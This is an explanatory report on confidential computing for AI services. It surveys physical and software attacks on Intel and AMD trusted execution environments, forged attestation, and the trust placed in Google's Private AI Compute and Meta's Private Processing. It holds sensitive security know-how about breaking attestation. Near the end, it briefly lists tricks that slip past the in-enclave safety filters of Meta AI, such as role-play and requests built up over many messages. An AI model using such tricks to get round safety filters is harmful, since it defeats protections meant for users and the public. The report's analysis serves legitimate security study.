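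| Attack | Protection affected | Cost of parts | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with older DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Data from protected memory |
| WireTap (October 2025) | Intel SGX, on DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | A key that signs attestation reports |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Secret keys, in some cases including attestation keys |
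| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel TDX and SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on DDR5 memory | $159 | On TDX, the contents of protected memory and a forged attestation report |

Losing an attestation key does more damage than losing the contents of one machine's memory. In remarks quoted by The Hacker News, the TEE.fail researchers said they could pretend a customer's program was running in a TEE when it was not: "We can read your data and even provide you with incorrect output". The app on the doctor's computer would run every check correctly and still send the note to a machine that the host can read.

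The attack also affected confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs, although the researchers did not attack the GPUs themselves. NVIDIA's system relies on an Intel or AMD confidential virtual machine to attest to the system around the GPU. With stolen attestation keys, the researchers could run AI work with no TEE protection while the GPU's attestation still appeared valid.

Intel offers a stronger, optional setting for TDX. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers showed that they could read a victim's memory only under the default setting. But De Meulemeester and colleagues report that the forged attestation works under both settings, so a customer who chooses the stronger one is better protected but still can't fully rely on the attestation report.

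Researchers carried out all four attacks in laboratories. When The Hacker News reported TEE.fail, there was no evidence that anyone had used it against a real victim.

### The makers' replies

Intel and AMD did not dispute the TEE.fail results. In *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice published on the day of the announcement, Intel wrote that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" about such attacks. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it "does not plan to provide mitigations" because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. It gave the KU Leuven group the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. In *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its technical documentation, NVIDIA lists physical attack among the things its design does not protect against.

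These replies are consistent with what the companies had already published. AMD's threat model excluded physical attacks before the TEE.fail team reported its findings, so a customer who had read it would have had no grounds for complaint. But ANSSI observes that commercial suppliers often present confidential computing as giving remote computing the same protection as a machine on the customer's own premises. That would include protection from someone who opens the case, which the chip makers have never offered.

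KU Leuven's researchers say the weakness is in the hardware's architecture, so a software update will not remove it. The TEE.fail team suggested software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive.

Hardware makers can build chips that resist tampering when customers will pay for them. In November 2026 AMD announced devices designed to withstand "sophisticated physical attacks", according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. The devices are in AMD's Versal AI Edge line, which is separate from the server processors that cloud companies use for confidential virtual machines.

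### When the host owns the building

Excluding physical access is reasonable for most attackers, since a criminal in another country or another customer of the same cloud cannot open the server. But the company hosting the server can open it at any time, because it owns or leases the building, employs the technicians and schedules the maintenance. The exclusion therefore covers access that the host has every day.

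After WireTap, Intel recommended running servers in secure physical environments and using cloud companies that provide physical security (The Hacker News, 2025). This advice helps customers who are worried about burglars or a dishonest technician, but customers who turned to confidential computing to avoid trusting the cloud company would still have to trust it.

De Meulemeester and colleagues name three ways someone could get the access that DDRop requires: insiders at the data centre, tampering before the equipment is delivered, and a legal order that compels the host to cooperate. Guards at the data centre can't prevent the last two. Installation takes minutes, and the attacker can do the rest through software without returning. KU Leuven adds that Battering RAM can be used without leaving a trace on the machine.

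A defender of the technology can accept all of this and still reasonably argue that the attack would be hard to carry out on a large scale. A laboratory has one server and plenty of time, while a large host moves customers' work among many thousands of servers. To read everyone's data this way, the host would have to tamper with a great number of machines and keep its technicians quiet. A work order, a camera recording or a colleague's questions could expose an attack that leaves no trace in the server, and the host might then lose far more business than the data was worth. A rogue employee faces the same obstacles without the company's help. By the Consortium's standard of economic viability, the protection may well succeed against mass reading, even though the parts for the attack are cheap.

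The reply is weaker for a single valuable target. A host under a secret court order, or one interested in a particular competitor, might need to tamper with only a few machines, and it controls the cameras and the work orders. ANSSI's phrase "targeted, active attacks" describes this case. Stolen attestation keys weaken the reply further, because someone who can fake attestation reports doesn't have to tamper with every machine that receives data. Each report includes the chip's identifier, so a client could defend itself by accepting reports only from processors known to be in a guarded building, but it would usually have to get the list of those processors from the host.

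How much the exclusion of physical attacks matters depends on what the customer is protecting. An ordinary clinic has little reason to expect its cloud company to physically attack the hardware. For the most dangerous AI models, the research institute RAND asks for TEEs that include protection against physical attack.

### Attacks that need no visit

Data centre security does not protect against a host that attacks through software, and research published in 2026 showed that such an attack was possible. Tom's Hardware reports that an attack called Fabricked gave a malicious host full read and write access to the memory of virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, and let it forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time and required neither physical access nor code running inside the victim's virtual machine.

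*Mior* (2026), from the research group XCA, describes a second software-only break of SEV-SNP with much the same results. In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covered Mior together with Skyfall, which also exposes data in AMD's confidential virtual machines.

These findings count against the technology in a way that the physical attacks do not. SEV-SNP is meant to protect a virtual machine even when the hypervisor, the host software that runs and manages such machines, is malicious, so AMD cannot answer by pointing to its exclusion of physical attacks. Fabricked and Mior strongly support ANSSI's earlier verdict on the hostile administrator.

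Makers can often fix flaws of this kind. Intel and AMD issued software fixes for BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the KU Leuven team. ANSSI advises users to check the firmware version in each attestation report so that they can refuse machines without the latest fixes. A customer who does this is exposed mainly from when someone finds a flaw until the host installs the fix. Physical weaknesses last much longer, but an attacker needs physical access to the machine to exploit them.

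Hardware makers also exclude some software attacks. A side channel reveals hidden data through indirect signs, such as timing or patterns of memory use. Researchers showed that a host could trace how confidential virtual machines on Intel TDX use their memory. AMD considered whether this work affected its own products, and in *TDXRay* it classed the techniques as already known, documented and out of scope. How much such traces would reveal about a patient note depends on the program, and ANSSI warns that software alone cannot always prevent the leak.

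### Separate guarantees for three parties

Suppose that the hardware works perfectly and the host is shut out. The clinic would still have to consider the provider.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting the model and protecting users' data as separate aims, and a system can achieve one without the other. The model owner needs a guarantee about its weights, and the clinic, as data owner, needs a separate one about its note. The host, the paper's "service provider", wants to be able to give both guarantees.

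A provider can protect its model's weights and still leave the note exposed to the host. It can release the weights only to an attested TEE but decrypt prompts on an ordinary server before forwarding them, and the host can then read the note on that server. The provider could truthfully advertise that its model "runs in a trusted execution environment", but the clinic would gain almost nothing. To protect the note from the host, the clinic's app has to encrypt it so that only the program in the TEE can decrypt it.

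Even then, the program must decrypt the note to answer it. If the model owner builds that program, Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, neither the host nor the data owner can be sure that it contains no function for revealing the data. Attestation doesn't help much here, because it confirms that the program is the one the provider built, and the clinic's doubt is about the provider. Without a way to audit the program, the data owner "must explicitly trust the model owner, not just the service provider". Likewise, a host that builds the program could add a function that reveals the weights.

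The paper's remedy begins with access to the source code. Under what it calls shared source, the model owner and the host can both inspect the code. This may satisfy the two companies, but the clinic still can't inspect it. With open source, anyone can, including the clinic or an expert acting for it.

Outsiders who read the source code also need to check that the running program was built from it. The strongest check is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical program. Outsiders can then build the program themselves, compare it with the published version, and work out the measurement that an uncompromised TEE should report. If the build isn't reproducible, experts can analyse the finished program and compare it with the source, or an independent organisation can build it and publish the evidence.

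In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, a provider can publish the code that handles the note and still keep its model's weights secret. The program in the TEE is a general loader that can serve many different models, and it receives the weights separately, after attestation.

It also matters who controls the keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider that a host that owns the key service "essentially has access" to it and could bypass its rules to decrypt the weights. ANSSI likewise finds that customers must still trust the cloud company under "bring your own key" schemes, in which they create a key and hand it to that company. The model owner can run the key service elsewhere or put it inside the TEE, but both are hard to engineer, and a mistake could expose the weights.

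Anthropic was selling access to its own models when it co-wrote this analysis, which sets out the conditions under which customers would not have to take such a company at its word. The paper gives design principles and is not evidence that Claude meets them.

### What NVIDIA's design leaves out

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the parties more finely, into seven, including the model provider, the "enterprise data owner", the platform operator, the application developer and the authority that releases keys. It states what the others rely on each party to do and what that party must not receive. The platform operator, for example, has to launch the system correctly and keep it available, although it can always switch the machine off. It should never see unencrypted weights, model keys or the contents of working memory.

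NVIDIA asks for less on source code than Pattern Labs and Anthropic do. It expects the parties to agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network connections and logging rules, without unrestricted access to each other's proprietary code. But it allows that more demanding users may still need source review, outside audits or reproducible builds, especially where the code handles customers' data. An AI service that reads patient notes is such a case, so the two documents differ less than they first seem to.

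NVIDIA claims protection against a host administrator who reads a virtual machine's memory, an attacker who copies unencrypted weights from a disk, and the usual debugging and administrative tools. It then lists what the design does not cover:

- a malicious software image from the model provider
- vulnerable code that runs the model inside the TEE
- logging of users' data by the application itself
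- a compromised administrator of attestation or key release
- side channels
- physical attack

The last two are mainly open to the host. The first four depend on people the clinic's provider usually employs or chooses, because the provider supplies the software, writes the application and often decides when to release the keys.

NVIDIA can leave logging out because it has a different customer in mind. Its enterprise data owner is an organisation, such as a hospital group, that deploys a model in an environment it controls and decides which requests may enter, what the application records, and for how long. If the application copies patient notes into a log, the hospital group can have its own developers stop this.

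The clinic has no such power over a chatbot that it reaches through a website. The chatbot's provider may add logging for an ordinary reason, such as finding out why the model gave a bad answer, and this requires no break-in. If the approved program copies each note to a file outside the TEE, the chip will still sign a genuine report, with the expected measurement, confirming that the approved program is running.

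## Google's Private AI Compute: the claim and the auditor's condition

Attestation confirms that a machine is running an approved program, so a great deal depends on who approves it, and in Google's Private AI Compute that is Google. The service lets a phone send private data to the company's Gemini models for tasks too heavy for the phone, such as summarising voice recordings in more languages. In *Private AI Compute*, the announcement of 11 November 2025, Google vice president Yagnik (2025) wrote that personal data stays private to the user and "is not accessible to anyone else, not even Google".

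Google had commissioned a review from the security company NCC Group, whose *Public Report* (2025) appeared the same day. In the full version, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025), Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that Google had "robustly limited" the risk of exposing users' data, "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so".

The two statements agree if "Google" means individual employees, but the auditors contradict the announcement if it means the company, as many readers will have taken it to. SiliconANGLE (2025) inferred from the memory encryption in AMD's SEV-SNP that Google "has no way of viewing users' data". But Google also supplies the program that runs inside the encrypted memory, and that program has to read the data.

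### From the phone to Google's chips

The phone encrypts a request and sends it through a relay that hides the phone's internet address from Google. The relay is run by Cloudflare or Fastly, two outside network companies. The request then reaches a front-end server. One group of servers chooses a machine to run the model, and another checks the answer against Google's policies and for copyrighted material before it goes back to the phone.

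All three groups of servers run in trusted execution environments (TEEs) on ordinary processors. The model runs on tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that Google designs. Google's technical brief, *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), describes the protection on the TPU machines as "comparable to a typical TEE". Google is the provider, the host and the designer of the chip that processes the readable text.

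Borg Prime, the system that assigns work to machines across Google's network, controls which servers may take part. When a front-end server starts, it sends Borg Prime its attestation report. If the report matches the software Google expects, Borg Prime issues a temporary signed pass. A separate key service, Keystore, holds the secret key for users' requests and uses it only for servers with a valid pass. The phone holds the matching public key and uses it to encrypt data, so that only a system with access to Keystore's secret key can decrypt it. Servers deeper in the system also use Borg Prime's passes to identify one another.

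In the clinic example, the app on the doctor's computer compared the hardware's report with a measurement it already had. In Google's design, according to Anderson and colleagues, the phone relies on Borg Prime to make that comparison. Google writes that its system checks servers against "internal reference values".

### Why the checks stop an employee and not the company

If a dishonest administrator has full control of one front-end server, the TEE should still prevent them from reading its memory. If they install altered software, the attestation report changes, Borg Prime does not issue the pass and Keystore does not decrypt the data. To get further, they would have to corrupt Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware, all of which Google runs under procedures meant to stop a single insider.

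Google as a company writes those procedures. If it approved a front-end server that also copied users' data elsewhere, Borg Prime would issue the pass, Keystore would decrypt the requests and the phone would detect nothing wrong. Every check would work as intended, because each establishes that Google has approved the software.

A group of colluding employees falls somewhere in between. Google claims protection against "any single or coordinated insider access", but the auditors consider one insider at a time when they discuss Borg Prime, Keystore and the chips. Anderson and colleagues do not estimate how many people, in how many teams, would have to collude to defeat the protection.

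The relay offers some protection even against Google as a whole. Google can't link a request to an internet address without help from Cloudflare or Fastly, which would break their contracts by helping. The auditors thought a court order was the most likely way to get that help. But hiding the address does little to protect the privacy of a patient note, because the note contains the patient's name.

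Google also designed the system to discard each request once the session ends. If the system does this, Google can't recover old requests even if it later changes its mind. It would also have no old prompts to preserve under a court order like the one OpenAI received, so the court would have to order Google to start recording.

### What the auditors examined

Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work. They spent 21 on the architecture in April and May 2025, 64 on selected components between June and September, and the other 15 preparing the public report.

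The review excluded the phone apps that use the service and the AMD-based platform that isolates its servers. Its finding about insiders therefore assumes that AMD's platform protects the servers from an administrator of the host, a protection that the Fabricked and Mior attacks broke in 2026. Neither the attacks nor the audit establishes whether Google's own servers were vulnerable.

The consultants also had to rely in places on what Google showed or told them. They watched by screen share as Google deliberately crashed three programs and demonstrated that none saved a copy of its memory. They could not confirm Google's statement that only those three programs handle raw user data. They did a "light-touch" review of more than 370 internal services that the programs may contact and found few obvious privacy concerns.

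Anderson and colleagues listed eleven findings and rated three of them medium, four low and four informational. They rated none high or critical. Two of the medium findings concerned attackers who might overload the service, which would not expose anyone's data. Google replied that it was fixing both.

The third was that the timing of requests might, under certain conditions, reveal which user had sent one. The auditors thought this hard to exploit but called timing attacks the "most prominent risk to the privacy of users", partly because a lone insider could conceivably carry one out with little chance of detection. Google called the risk theoretical because the traffic of many users hides any one of them. The auditors agreed that this helps and understood that Google was working on a further remedy. The finding still slightly weakens the part of the claim that the audit otherwise supports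 best.

One lesser finding was that a tool for investigating crashes gave developers access to programs' output, which might contain private text. Google replied that its systems remove user data from this output, and that code review or release audits would expose anyone who disabled the removal. That is a good answer to the risk of a rogue developer, but not to the risk from Google itself, because the reviewers are also its employees.

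At launch, Google published digests of its server programs in a public ledger. A digest is a fingerprint of a program, like an attestation measurement. Outsiders cannot tell from a digest what the program does or whether a particular server is running it. The auditors found that only Google, and people it admitted to its internal systems, could check whether anyone had compromised the service.

### What Google has delivered since

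Google promised in November 2025 that a future release would let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence from phones and servers. The experts could then confirm that the evidence covered only programs that Google had endorsed for this service and that third parties could examine. Google also promised more audits and rewards for researchers who found flaws.

Google DeepMind made the next major announcement on 23 September 2026, in *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026). *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Google had by then published an updated brief, a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Outsiders therefore had more to examine than at the launch ten months earlier. But according to this report, devices "will be able to" verify the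 software before they send personal data, which means that this check was not yet available.

If phones refused any program missing from the public record, Google could still approve one that copied users' data, but it would have to list that program where researchers might notice it. Researchers would need to be able to inspect the program itself, because a fingerprint alone would show only that something had changed.

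Private AI Compute has so far erased all context when a task ends, but Google plans to store context between sessions. It would be encrypted with keys held only on the user's devices and decrypted inside a TEE whenever the model needs it. A thief could not read the stored data, and neither could Google while the user was away. But a dishonestly approved program could read months of a person's history in one session, rather than the single request it could read today.

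### How much of Google's power is unavoidable

Anderson and colleagues defend the design with an argument from physics and economics. An AI model has to run on a physical machine that processes the data in readable form, and whoever designs and builds that machine could add a hidden channel that leaks the data. Known mathematical remedies are far too slow. Users must therefore trust the hardware maker, here Google, and the auditors conclude that Google's power over the data is "logically unavoidable". They say basing approvals on Borg Prime "fits well within that model".

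The argument is sound for the chips but weaker for Borg Prime. To read data through its hardware, Google would have to design a leak into a TPU, manufacture it and install it, which would involve many engineers and be hard to limit to a few users. Approving altered server software would take much less work and could begin and end within a day. Even if users have to accept the hardware risk, they have no reason to accept the software risk too if Google could remove it or make it visible.

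Other companies arrange approval differently. The small software company sol pbc sells an optional cloud service for its journal app, using confidential hardware in Microsoft's cloud. jer and extro (2026), in *confidential processing*, write that the values the app checks against are part of its open-source release, so the company cannot alter them "without visibly shipping everyone a new release". Although this is a vendor's description of its own product, which runs a small model for far fewer people than Google serves, it describes a commercial service that makes the decisive check on the user's machine, against public values. A host can also have no power of approval. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that when Apple runs its private AI service on Google's cloud, Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved.

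The auditors wrote that they knew of no "commercially reasonable" protection that Google had left out. That may have been a fair judgement of a first release, but Google had not yet included outside inspection, which it planned to add and so presumably considered commercially reasonable.

Google has since brought AMD into a related product, the TPU 8tx, announced in November 2026. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that AMD's technology checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it access to protected memory. Google is aiming the product at governments and regulated businesses, but key security details remain unpublished. Because AMD's technology does the hardware check, customers no longer depend on Google alone for it, though they still have to trust the TPU that Google designed.

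### Computing on text the server cannot read

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the hardware maker's power too. It lets a computer add and multiply numbers it can't read. Given encrypted versions of 3 and 4, a server can produce an encrypted 7 without learning any of the three numbers. The user's device encrypts the prompt, the server runs the whole model on the encrypted numbers, and only the user can decrypt the result. The provider can keep its weights secret because they never leave the server.

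In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) note that this protection is mathematical and requires no trust in the server's hardware or software. The server can still detect the length of the prompt and answer, and the encryption alone doesn't stop it from returning a wrong answer.

Computing on encrypted data takes a lot of computation because the usual method supports only addition, multiplication and moving numbers around, so programmers have to approximate every other operation in a model with long chains of these. An encrypted number can also be multiplied only so many times before the server must refresh it, which is slow. Jayashankar and colleagues needed 5,890 refreshes for one pass of Llama-3-8B, a small model by current standards, over a prompt of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words).

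That pass took 43 seconds to reach the first token of the answer on eight of NVIDIA's B200 processors. On one, it took 241 seconds, about 12,000 times as long as the 0.02 seconds it took without encryption. Progress has been quick. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time for a prompt of the same length to between 21.6 and 41.2 seconds on eight processors, depending on the processor type. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) reports a speed on one processor that works out to about six minutes, 4.51 times faster than an earlier method on the same hardware.

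These figures cover only the first token, and a useful answer needs hundreds. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes a server that generates the later tokens too, under encryption and while the user is offline. Its test model, GPT-2 small, dates from 2019 and is far smaller than Llama-3-8B. Processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds on one processor, and each new token took another 544 seconds. At that rate, a 200-token referral letter would take more than a day. The auditors were right that Google could not run Gemini this way.

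### Splitting the work between companies

Multi-party computation hides data by dividing it among several servers. Suppose a user wants to triple 37 without revealing it. The user sends a random number, 112, to one server and −75 to another, so that the two add up to 37. Each server triples its share, and the user adds the results, 336 and −225, to get 111. Neither server learns the original number, but together they could work it out. The protection therefore depends on the servers belonging to organisations that will not collude.

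The main obstacle has been that some steps in a language model require the computers to exchange messages. Jayashankar and colleagues cite BOLT, a system that combines multi-party computation with homomorphic encryption. Even over a fast local network, BOLT took 91 seconds to process 128 tokens with BERT-Base, an early, small language model.

The auditors called the approach "infeasible in practice" for AI and expected no change in the foreseeable future. Less than a year later, *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026), by researchers at Google and the University of Maryland, reported a design that undermines that assessment. The design divides a user's query between two servers without revealing anything about it to either. The servers do no more work than running the model normally would take, and the user can check that the answer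 is correct. The method is 11 to 14 times faster than the best earlier one.

This arrangement works for open-weight models, whose weights are public. Google keeps Gemini's weights secret, so to do something similar it would probably have to entrust them to an independent company or find a way to hide them as well. That would be a serious commercial sacrifice, but it is a different obstacle from the one the auditors described. Google relies on Cloudflare and Fastly to hide users' addresses from itself, so the design already divides some trust between companies.

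### Running a model at home

A user can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, so no provider receives the text. jer and extro say most mainstream computers can run the small model in their journal app, and they built their cloud service for people whose machines are too old. Larger models are harder to run this way. According to Gupta and colleagues, Llama 2-70B needs 140 gigabytes of storage to run locally, compared with 179 megabytes with their two servers, and people who insist on local processing usually have to use a less capable model.

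The clinic could draft its referral letters this way. It would still depend on the makers of its computer and software, and it would have to keep criminals out itself, which Google almost certainly does better. Local processing on a Pixel also still depends on Google, because Google writes the phone's operating system. But a researcher who owns the phone can at least examine the software on it, which isn't possible with a server in Google's data centre.

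"Unavoidable" is therefore accurate for only part of what the auditors concluded. As long as a model works on readable text, whoever builds the hardware could in principle read it, and anyone who wants Gemini's abilities has to accept that for now. That does not mean Google must also be able to approve a change to the server software without outsiders noticing. If a small open model can handle the task, the user does not have to send the text to Google's servers at all.

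## Meta's Private Processing: a design that treats Meta as the attacker

Meta's messaging app WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so the company's servers relay them without being able to read them. To summarize those messages, a model needs their unencrypted text. Phones cannot run the largest models, and sending the text to an ordinary Meta server would let Meta read it. In April 2025 Meta announced Private Processing, which is meant to let models on its servers process messages without giving Meta access to them. The first planned uses were summaries of unread messages and writing suggestions.

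Google kept the power to approve its own server software without outsiders noticing. Meta had less freedom to do the same because it had long told WhatsApp users that it could not read their messages.

### How a request travels

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), a white paper last updated on 20 October 2026, describes the current design. The app first obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it is a genuine copy of WhatsApp without identifying the user. It then contacts Meta through a relay at Fastly, which removes the user's internet address. Without access to the user's identity, Meta's system picks a machine with a trusted execution environment (TEE) for the request.

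Before sending any text, WhatsApp checks the TEE's attestation report. It compares the report with approved values on the phone, whereas Google's design at launch relied on Google's servers for that comparison. The app carries AMD's root key, to confirm that the chip is genuine, and a key from Cloudflare, which keeps a transparency log of the software Meta has released. If the program in the TEE has no valid entry in the log, the app does not connect.

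The app encrypts the request with a temporary key that only it and the TEE hold. A coordinating program in the TEE passes the text to the models, which run in other TEEs with NVIDIA GPUs. These programs do not store the text. In a multi-turn conversation, the app resends the history with each question.

Meta's design also covers the application's own logging, which NVIDIA's threat model leaves out. Text-based log lines leave the TEE only if they match a list of permitted patterns, and that list is part of the software the chip measures. An engineer who loosened the filter would change the measurement, and phones would reject the program unless Meta had entered the new version in Cloudflare's log.

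The relay also makes it harder to single out one person, a goal Meta calls "non-targetability". A host gains little by tampering with a few servers if it cannot direct its target to them. For some features, the app connects directly once the system has picked a machine, and Meta may then see the user's address. In those cases, Meta relies on choosing machines at random from a pool of a minimum size and strictly limiting retries.

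### Which attackers Meta names

In the white paper, Meta lists three kinds of attacker: malicious or compromised insiders with access to its infrastructure, outside vendors with access to parts of it, and users who target other users. The list does not include Meta as an organisation. Meta considers insiders and vendors separately and puts collusion with its hardware vendors out of scope.

The list implies that Private Processing protects people from Meta's employees, as Google's system protects them from Google's, and elsewhere in the paper Meta also treats itself as a potential attacker. It names itself and WhatsApp as examples of the "unauthorized entities" that a TEE should keep from viewing data. It has Fastly distribute some of the keys that phones use, so that Meta cannot give one user a distinctive key and recognise them by it. It also says the log prevents "Meta (or any other party)"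 from deploying compromised software without outsiders discovering it.

Under that last promise, Meta says that any attempt to weaken the protection must either fail or become "publicly discoverable", so Meta might still run software that weakens it for a while before anyone noticed.

Meta's measures against physical attack include standard security controls at its data centres, which do not restrain the company that runs them.

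### Two audits before launch

Meta had two security companies examine the system before it launched. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from a 12-week review: eight high-severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. Meta fully fixed 16 of them before launch and partly fixed four, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*. Meta chose not to fix the other eight, all low or informational, and gave a reason for each.

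NCC Group, which also audited Google's system, spent 115 person-days reviewing the message-summarising service in the first half of 2025. Its report, *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), lists 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four, and left one low-risk finding open because of planned development.

Many of the serious faults undermined attestation. Meta's system left some inputs out of the measurement, so someone could have tampered with them to interfere with the program while the chip still reported the expected value. Trail of Bits reported the first four faults in the table, and Bakos Lang and colleagues reported the last two.

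| Fault | Who could have used it | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The system loaded some settings after the measurement | An insider at Meta | The system accepts only settings that pass strict checks |
| The measurement left out data describing the machine's hardware | Whoever controlled the host's software | Tampering with this data now changes the measurement |
| The app believed the firmware's own statement of its patch level | Someone who had compromised old firmware | The app checks the level against a certificate signed by AMD |
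| An attacker could reuse an old attestation report | Someone who had broken into one TEE once | Each report includes a random value from the app |
| Phones received the relay system's encryption keys from Meta | Meta itself | Fastly distributes the keys |
| Old software versions stayed valid indefinitely | Someone able to run an old version with known flaws | Versions expire |

Trail of Bits also found that the app did not check whether an attested chip belonged to Meta, so a genuine AMD chip in an attacker's possession could have passed. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in the external log. Bakos Lang and colleagues judged hardware attacks infeasible only if the log includes these identities. The list still comes from the host, but outsiders can inspect it.

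The protocol flaw that Muhammad Usama Sardar's team reported in 2026 also affected Private Processing, so fixing the reuse of old reports did not solve every problem with its attestation.

### Why an outsider test could have missed them

In an ordinary penetration test, a company pays testers to attack its service from the internet, as a criminal would. The testers treat the company's own machines and settings as things to defend. Under that threat model, Meta's ability to change a settings file on a Meta server is not a fault, because any company can do that with its own servers. This ability becomes a serious fault only when the company promises that it cannot read what the server is processing.

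The key distribution fault is the clearest example. Before the fix, a tester posing as a criminal would have found phones receiving valid keys from Meta, with no break-in or malfunction. Bakos Lang and colleagues still counted the fault among their three most notable findings, because Meta could have served malicious keys and broken its promises on privacy and non-targetability. Three of Trail of Bits' four medium-severity issues also concerned credentials or keys that could be used to undermine users' anonymity.

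Other faults would have mattered even to users who trusted Meta. For example, a criminal who broke into one TEE could have reused its attestation report to run a fake service from anywhere, and WhatsApp users' phones would have accepted it as genuine.

Trail of Bits concluded that the problems came from how Meta had built and deployed the system, not from fundamental flaws in the TEE model. It expects other companies to make the same mistakes. That is a fair reading of this audit, but the hardware has since failed too. Private Processing relies on AMD's SEV-SNP, and Meta still writes in the white paper that the "main remaining attack vector" for a malicious host is to make the service unavailable. That claim is too confident after Fabricked and Mior, the software attacks that exposed the memory of SEV-SNP machines in 2026. WhatsApp does refuse chips whose firmware is older than a set minimum,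 which helps once AMD has issued a fix and Meta has raised the minimum.

### What Meta could still do

Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that users must trust Meta not to hide malicious behaviour in software that is not open source, to guard its signing keys, and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly. This protects users better than the system at Google, where NCC Group found that the company could expose users' data on its own. To do the same, Meta would have to hide a malicious change from researchers who can examine its server programs, or get help from another company.

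How much protection this gives depends on how well researchers can check the server programs. Meta promises to give "eligible researchers" the compiled programs, which are much harder to understand than source code. Bakos Lang and colleagues want open source and reproducible builds for everything. Trail of Bits rated the lack of reproducible builds as high severity and still described full reproducibility as challenging after Meta's fixes.

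Researchers may also get a program late, because Meta may withhold one that contains a security fix a supplier has asked it to keep confidential. The delay is typically up to 90 days, and phones can accept the program in the meantime. Cloudflare's log also lacks the mathematical structure that exposes any later change to an entry in some transparency logs, so outsiders have to trust Cloudflare to keep the log honestly.

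The phone app is another gap, because Meta writes it and it performs the decisive check. Its source code is not public. Researchers can reverse-engineer the released app, but Bakos Lang and colleagues expected verifying its behaviour to take significant work.

Meta also keeps its models and their standing instructions private and logs only their fingerprints. This matters most when a model searches the web, because outsiders cannot read its instructions on what to leave out of its queries. If a question needs recent information, the model writes a search query in the TEE and sends it in readable form to Meta, which forwards it to a search company. Each prompt can produce up to five queries of up to 100 characters each. Meta does not attach the user's identity, shows the user the exact queries, and lets the user turn searching off, but 100 characters is enough for a patient's name and diagnosis.

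### Incognito Chat

Private Processing at first covered only tasks such as summaries. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) points out that when users asked Meta AI, the company's chatbot, a question inside WhatsApp, Meta still received it in readable form. On 13 May 2026, Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) announced Incognito Chat, which runs whole text conversations with Meta AI through Private Processing. Meta planned to release it in WhatsApp and the separate Meta AI app over the following months. A planned feature, Side Chat, will answer private questions about an existing WhatsApp conversation.

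Meta contrasts Incognito Chat with other companies' private modes, in which the provider can still read the chat. The contrast is fair, but the announcement also promises that "no one — not even Meta — can read your conversations", and web searches are an exception because a query may contain part of what the user typed.

Both companies did their audits before Incognito Chat existed. Bakos Lang and colleagues reviewed a service in which each model ran on a single GPU, and warned that if a later version spread a model over several GPUs, data could be intercepted on the links between them. Meta now acknowledges that those links are unencrypted on its current NVIDIA hardware when a feature needs more than one GPU. It considers the risk limited because the links are very fast and nobody sells equipment to tap them. It does not say which features use several GPUs.

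Christakis and Swire, two law professors, describe Incognito Chat as the first real deployment of the "Sealed Mode" that Christakis had proposed two months earlier. They conclude that Meta can't train on these conversations, have staff review them or use them for advertising, because it can't read them. They inferred the point about advertising from the design, since Meta had not explicitly addressed it. The inference assumes that no information about the text leaves the TEE for use in advertising. Search queries do leave the TEE, though without the user's identity. Christakis and Swire wrote within days of the announcement and did not test the TEE.

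Because of this design, Meta AI loses the context once the user leaves the chat, so someone who discusses an illness over several weeks has to explain it again each time.

### Abuse, liability and police access

In Private Processing, Meta's staff cannot look through conversations for abuse; only automated filters inside the TEE can. The model refuses some requests, and separate safety programs can block others. Meta designed the system so that it cannot infer whether these programs blocked a request, even from the amount of data passing between programs. Unless a user reports the conversation, nobody at Meta learns that a dangerous request was made or refused.

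Christakis and Swire list what such filters miss: ambiguous requests, new tricks, role-play that hides the user's real intention, and harmful requests built up over many messages. Filters on ordinary services miss these too, but a human reviewer there might catch them. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* asks who can scrutinise an AI system when its own maker cannot see what people ask it. Researchers can test the model with their own questions, which would reveal some of its faults but not how people are using it.

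The design may also reduce Meta's legal exposure. Recent American lawsuits against chatbot companies, including those over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, depend on what the company knew or should have known. A provider that monitors chats closely creates evidence that a plaintiff can use against it, but Meta would have almost no record of an Incognito Chat. Christakis and Swire expect plaintiffs to argue instead that Meta should have known enough to prevent the harm, which would shift attention from individual conversations to how Meta designed its filters.

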